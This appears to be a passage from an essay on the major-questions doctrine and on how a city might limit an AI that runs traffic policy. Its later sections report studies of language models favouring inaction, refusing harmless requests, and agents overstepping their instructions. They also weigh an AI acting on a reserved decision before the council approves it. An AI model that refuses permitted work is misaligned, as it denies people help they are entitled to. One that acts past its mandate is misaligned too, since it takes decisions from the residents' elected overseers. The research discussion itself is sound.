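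He traces the doctrine to a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer at high exposures. Congress had told the Secretary of Labor to protect workers from toxic materials as far as feasible. The Secretary treated no level of a carcinogen as safe and set the strictest limit that industry could meet. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, thought this reading would give the Secretary "unprecedented power over American industry". He held that the Secretary must first find a "significant risk". For example, he suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant.

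In limiting the Secretary's power, Stevens also helped decide how much cancer risk the law would tolerate. Justice William Rehnquist would have struck down the provision because, in his view, Congress had improperly handed that choice to the Secretary "and, derivatively, to this Court".

Defenders of the doctrine answer that judges can only block a measure, which sends the question back to Congress. Judges can't cancel student debt or design a power grid, and they must wait for someone to sue. Defenders can add that somebody has to settle disputes about an agency's power, and that the agency has an obvious interest in the outcome. The EPA's repeal suggests that this interest can lead an agency to claim too little power as well as too much.

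These replies are strongest when the legislature can respond. Congress finds it hard to pass a new statute, so a court's decision to block a measure may last for decades, whereas a city council can vote the following month. If the commissioner or a tribunal stops the AI from lowering the speed limit, the councillors can approve the lower limit themselves after a delay of a few weeks. The objection is therefore much weaker in the city than in Washington, provided that reviewers may only suspend a measure and refer it to the council. If they could also rewrite the measure, they would be making traffic policy, much as Stevens helped to make policy on benzene.

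The developer is harder to constrain. A company that sells one model to 200 cities can change what counts as a consequential action in all of them with a single update, and no city council can overrule the change by a vote. Even an update that made the model more cautious would change decisions in every city to fit one company's view of what is dangerous. A city can keep some control by enforcing the model's permissions on its own computers, where an update to the model can't alter them, and by using a system it could replace with a competitor's.

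## Checking for a bias toward inaction

A reviewer who may only suspend a measure and refer it to the council can't write traffic policy, but can keep the old policy in place for as long as the council does nothing. Similarly, under the major-questions doctrine, a government agency needs clear authorization to do something large and new, but none to leave things as they are. Critics conclude that the doctrine favors whatever already exists, even if nobody would choose it today.

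### Kagan's objection and Capozzi's reply

The objection builds on Justice Kagan's point that Congress writes broad statutes because it can't foresee every problem. If a court insists on a specific grant of power, an agency can't act in the cases nobody foresaw. In her *West Virginia* dissent, which Postell (2024) quotes in *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?*, she called the doctrine a "get-out-of-text-free" card. Her *Nebraska* dissent applied the same reasoning to a statute written for emergencies, which would be of little use if it covered only the kinds of relief someone had thought of beforehand.

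Capozzi, who defends the doctrine, agrees with Kagan about its effect but disagrees about whether that effect is a fault. He writes that past Congresses were "rarely clairvoyant enough" to authorize specific answers to unforeseeable problems, and that this is how the doctrine restrains the executive.

His defense, like Gorsuch's, starts from the President's veto. In his example, a President changes environmental law under a decades-old statute. Both chambers vote to repeal the statute, then to repeal the new rule, then to cut off the agency's money. The President vetoes all three bills, which leaves his rule as the status quo. Authorizing a measure by statute takes 218 of the 435 representatives, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the President's signature, while removing one that the President wants to keep takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

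The student-debt plan nearly fits this pattern. In the spring of 2023 both chambers voted to overturn it, President Biden vetoed their resolution, and the plan ended only when the Supreme Court ruled against it a few weeks later. In that case, at least, the ruling matched what a majority of the sitting Congress wanted.

Defenders who think coercive rules should be hard to make see a bias toward inaction as part of the doctrines' purpose. But inaction also harms people, such as a worker who breathes benzene because no rule forbids it, even though no legislator voted for that harm.

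Postell reports that two other critics, the law professors Daniel Deacon and Leah Litman, argue that the doctrine entrenches minority parties and interest groups, which can win by blocking a bill. They also think it helps Republicans, because Democratic voters are concentrated in cities, which makes it harder for their party to win Congress and gives it more reason to work through agencies.

### Did legislatures answer?

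The defense depends on legislatures being able to act once a court sends a question back to them. *The Major Questions Doctrine* calls this too optimistic, arguing that Congress's ability to settle such questions has broken down over the past decade or two. The record after six rulings against agencies gives some support to both sides.

| Ruling | Power the agency lost | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
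| Tobacco (2000) | Regulating tobacco | Granted the power in 2009, with limits |
| *Utility Air* (2014) | Requiring permits because of greenhouse gases alone | Granted no new power |
| *Alabama Realtors* (2021) | Banning evictions | Granted no new power |
| *NFIB* (2022) | Requiring vaccination or testing at large employers | Granted no new power; the Senate had voted against the rule |
| *West Virginia* (2022) | Shifting electricity away from coal | Subsidized clean power in 2022, but gave the EPA no power to order the shift |
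| *Nebraska* (2023) | Canceling student debt | Granted no new power; both chambers had voted against the plan |

In only one of the six cases did Congress later grant the power the agency lacked, and that took nine years. The resulting tobacco statute lets the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes but not ban them, a choice the agency could not have made for Congress. That outcome supports the doctrine, but the long wait for rules on cigarettes counts against it.

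Capozzi counts the climate subsidies as a success, saying that *West Virginia* forced the President to compromise with Congress. This is doubtful, because Democrats had been negotiating over the subsidies since 2021. The President signed them into law less than seven weeks after the ruling, and no Republican voted for the bill.

The four blanks may mean that Congress was unable to act, or that it was content with the result, as the votes on vaccination and student debt suggest. A broader count points toward the first explanation. Richard Hasen, an election-law scholar, found in 2013 that Congress had overridden about twelve of the Supreme Court's readings of statutes per two-year term from 1975 to 1990, but fewer than three per term from 2001 to 2012.

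State legislatures can move faster, though not reliably. In 1987 New York's highest court struck down a health council's limits on indoor smoking, partly because the legislature had tried and failed to agree on the subject. The legislature passed its own limits in 1989. In 2014 the same court rejected New York City's cap on the size of sugary drinks for similar reasons, and the city council did not adopt the cap, though it had the power to. The German parliament responded to the 2021 climate ruling within months, but a German government normally has a majority in parliament.

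Legislators might not answer even when they can. Postell describes a long-standing political science theory that legislators delegate to avoid hard choices, as Schoenbrod also argues. If that is right, a court that returns a question to Congress may be returning it to people who were trying to avoid it. Schoenbrod would hope the ruling forces them to vote, but they can also let the question drop.

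### Repeal, non-enforcement and tariffs

The doctrine can also block deregulation. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), which lawyers often cite as an early example, the Supreme Court ruled against the FCC's attempt to excuse every long-distance telephone company except AT&T from filing its rates. The FCC relied on a power to "modify any requirement" of the statute, but Justice Scalia thought it "highly unlikely" that Congress had left it to the agency to decide whether an industry would be substantially rate-regulated. *The Major Questions Doctrine* doubts that this was a major-questions case, because Scalia relied mainly on the meaning of "modify" and on the central place of rate filing in the statute, but his reasoning still protected an existing regulation from repeal.

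An appeals court has used similar reasoning against a program of non-enforcement. In 2014 the Obama administration offered about four million parents of citizens and lawful residents a reprieve from deportation and permission to work. The Fifth Circuit blocked the program the following year, partly because it expected Congress to delegate such an important question expressly. The work permits mattered because they made the program more than a decision not to deport people.

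Agency inaction is much harder to challenge in court than agency action. An agency must give reasons when it adopts or repeals a rule, but since 1985 federal courts have generally refused to review a decision not to enforce one. An administration that dislikes a rule can therefore stop enforcing it without clear authorization. The EPA also cited the major-questions doctrine as a ground for withdrawing its climate rules.

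*Learning Resources* weakens the charge of partisanship, because the losing party was a Republican President with an ambitious program of his own. It also supports Capozzi's point about vetoes, since the Senate voted more than once in 2025 to end the emergencies behind the tariffs, yet the tariffs stayed until the Court ruled. But the case is better evidence about the Court than about the doctrine, because only three justices relied on the doctrine. The ruling also did not restore the old state of affairs at once. The Regulatory Review reported in July 2026 that officials were still working out complications with the refunds, and that the President had reimposed some tariffs under other statutes. Challengers were contesting those tariffs in court.

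### Do language models prefer to do nothing?

If a rule favors inaction, it matters whether the AI applying it is also biased toward inaction. Omission bias is people's tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared this bias in people and in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

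Researchers first gave AI models and 285 Americans the same 22 problems. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group, as when people must save water in a drought. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models endorsed inaction in the moral dilemmas more often than people did, whether or not the action would break a moral rule.

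Later experiments reworded the problems so that the same outcome sometimes required action and sometimes did not. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps many people and must decide whether to quit or stay. The models made the altruistic choice about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time on average when it only required carrying on as before. People made it about half the time in both cases.

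The models also had a separate bias toward the word "no". In everyday dilemmas adapted from an internet forum, switching between "Am I wrong to do this?" and "Am I wrong not to?" produced a yes-no gap of 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models. A city's AI with this bias might answer "no" both when asked whether to lower the speed limit and when asked whether to keep it.

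Training seems to cause both biases. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 and found the biases only in the one its developer had tuned as a chatbot, not in the untuned version or the one tuned on data from psychology experiments.

Those models date from 2024. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that included some later ones. In one of the 218 scenarios, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering by the road. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. A model that favors putting the deer down would answer yes to asking the friend and no to stopping him. Answering no both times shows a preference for inaction whatever happens to the deer, and answering yes both times shows a preference for intervening.

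| Model | No both times | Yes both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |

Three of the five models lean clearly toward inaction, while GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 said yes to both versions slightly more often than they said no to both. Among eight other models, the rate of saying no to both ranged from 6.3 to 55 percent. The larger model had a lower rate in each of three families. In Llama 3.1, for example, the rate was 49.1 percent for the small version and 11 percent for the large one.

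These rates overstate how often the problem would arise in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues chose scenarios on which five simulated philosophers disagreed. The five models in the table averaged 16.6 percent on those scenarios, but 7.5 percent on a random sample from the wider pool. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether newer models still lean further toward inaction than people do. "No" also means inaction in every scenario, so a model biased toward answering "no" would get the same score as one biased toward inaction.

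GPT-4o showed a marked preference for inaction in the first study and hardly any in the second. Differences in wording may partly explain this. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' answers. Not all models favor inaction in classic dilemmas, either. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, OpenAI's o1-mini advised pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley in 99.2 percent of 1,000 requests, compared with 41.5 percent for GPT-4o.

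A model can also refuse to choose. When asked whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, o1-mini refused to answer 33.1 percent of the time. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* sometimes had to repeat a question after ChatGPT or Claude replied that an AI has no moral preferences. Lee and colleagues ruled out refusals in their instructions, so their figures don't capture the possibility that a cautious agent might stop rather than choose.

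Models sometimes refuse requests that raise no moral difficulty. XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests published in 2023, includes questions such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused more than a third of them outright. Developers say they want to avoid this. Anthropic's constitution says that excessive caution carries real risks and that failing to help usually has a downside. OpenAI's Model Spec says that a model should not refuse unless a higher-priority rule requires it. Neither statement shows how the models behave, and the Llama result suggests that a developer can train a model to prefer inaction without meaning to.

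Agents carrying out tasks often err toward action instead. Those tested by Zhang and colleagues overstepped their instructions in about a fifth of runs. A city therefore can't infer from a model's cautious advice that it will be cautious with the controls, or the reverse. An agent halfway through a task may overstep because it treats finishing as the default and stopping to ask as the intervention, but nobody seems to have tested this.

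### Nine lives

Suppose the AI correctly concludes that it may not lower the speed limit to 30 km/h across the city without the council's approval. The lower limit would prevent six deaths a year. If the council approves it after 18 months, the lower limit would have prevented nine deaths during the wait.

However, the council might have refused to lower the limit. In the earlier example, the lower limit prevented six deaths a year but added 1.5 million hours of travel, worth 15 million at 10 an hour. Leaving injuries aside, a council that weighs lives against hours would approve the limit only if it valued preventing a death at more than 2.5 million. If its figure is 3 million, the limit has a net benefit of 3 million a year, and waiting 18 months loses 4.5 million. If its figure is 2 million, the limit has a net cost of 3 million a year, and an AI that acted at once would lose the same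 4.5 million by the council's own standard. Nine more people would be alive in the second case too, but the residents' representatives would have judged that this did not justify the added travel time.

On these figures, the AI should act first whenever it thinks the council is more likely than not to agree. That is an argument against having reserved decisions at all, because an AI that favors a measure can usually persuade itself that the council would favor it too. The arithmetic leaves out the value of having the council decide, which was the reason for reserving the decision. It also leaves out a reason to act first, which is that the nine deaths would be permanent, while the city could later remove the speed signs.

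The length of the wait matters more than any of this. If the council voted within six weeks, expected deaths would fall from nine to about 0.7, and the council would still make the decision.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to apply the four questions to stopping a measure as well as starting one. If the AI needs approval to lower speed limits across the city, it should also need approval to raise them again, or to switch off the signals at every pedestrian crossing. The rule can't cover every omission, because at any moment there are thousands of things the AI is not doing, and it would have to ask permission for each. A workable version would cover withdrawing existing measures and failures to do what the mandate orders, such as lowering the limit on a street with three serious injuries.

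The city can test for a bias toward inaction with pairs like the deer scenario. It could ask the AI whether to issue an order lowering the limit and, in a separate session, whether to cancel one that takes effect tomorrow. It should then ask both questions again, reworded so that "yes" means doing nothing, to distinguish a bias against acting from a tendency to answer "no".

Asking the AI to correct itself is easier but may backfire. When Lee and colleagues told eight models to imagine the reversed situation before answering, the average rate of double refusals rose from 30 to 56.7 percent. Asking them instead to reason step by step lowered it to 14 percent, but the rate of saying yes to both versions more than doubled, from 6.2 to 14.3 percent. For an AI with decision authority, that increase could outweigh the benefit of fewer double refusals.

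A second remedy is to require the AI, whenever it stops at a reserved decision, to tell the council what it recommends and the likely effect of each month of delay. For the speed limit, that effect is half a death and 125,000 hours saved for travellers. The mandate can still treat silence as a refusal, but the council should have to vote within a fixed time, so that refusals are recorded by name. The drawback is that forty reports a month at fifteen minutes each would take councillors ten hours, and those who skim them will end up approving recommendations in batches. The AI would also gain influence over the agenda, since it would choose which questions to raise and how to estimate the deaths.

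The council could instead grant the power in advance for a limited time. It might let the AI lower the limit for six months if the AI forecasts that this would prevent at least three deaths in that time. The old limit would then return unless the council voted to keep the new one. This avoids the harm caused by waiting, but only for measures the city can undo. It would not suit the face-recognition cameras, because the city can't restore people's privacy once it has recorded where they went. Charges can also be awkward to return, as the tariff refunds show.

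Six months may also be too short for road deaths to show whether the lower limit works. Suppose the city normally has twelve deaths a year. It would then expect six in half a year, or three if the limit works as forecast. Even if the limit had no effect, chance would produce three or fewer deaths in about 15 percent of such periods. The council would have to judge the trial by something more frequent, such as injuries or measured speeds.

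Expiry dates can also fail. Once drivers are used to the lower limit, it becomes the status quo, and councillors who would never have voted to introduce it may renew it without much thought. US presidents have kept the national emergency declared over Iran in 1979 in force this way, by renewing it every year.
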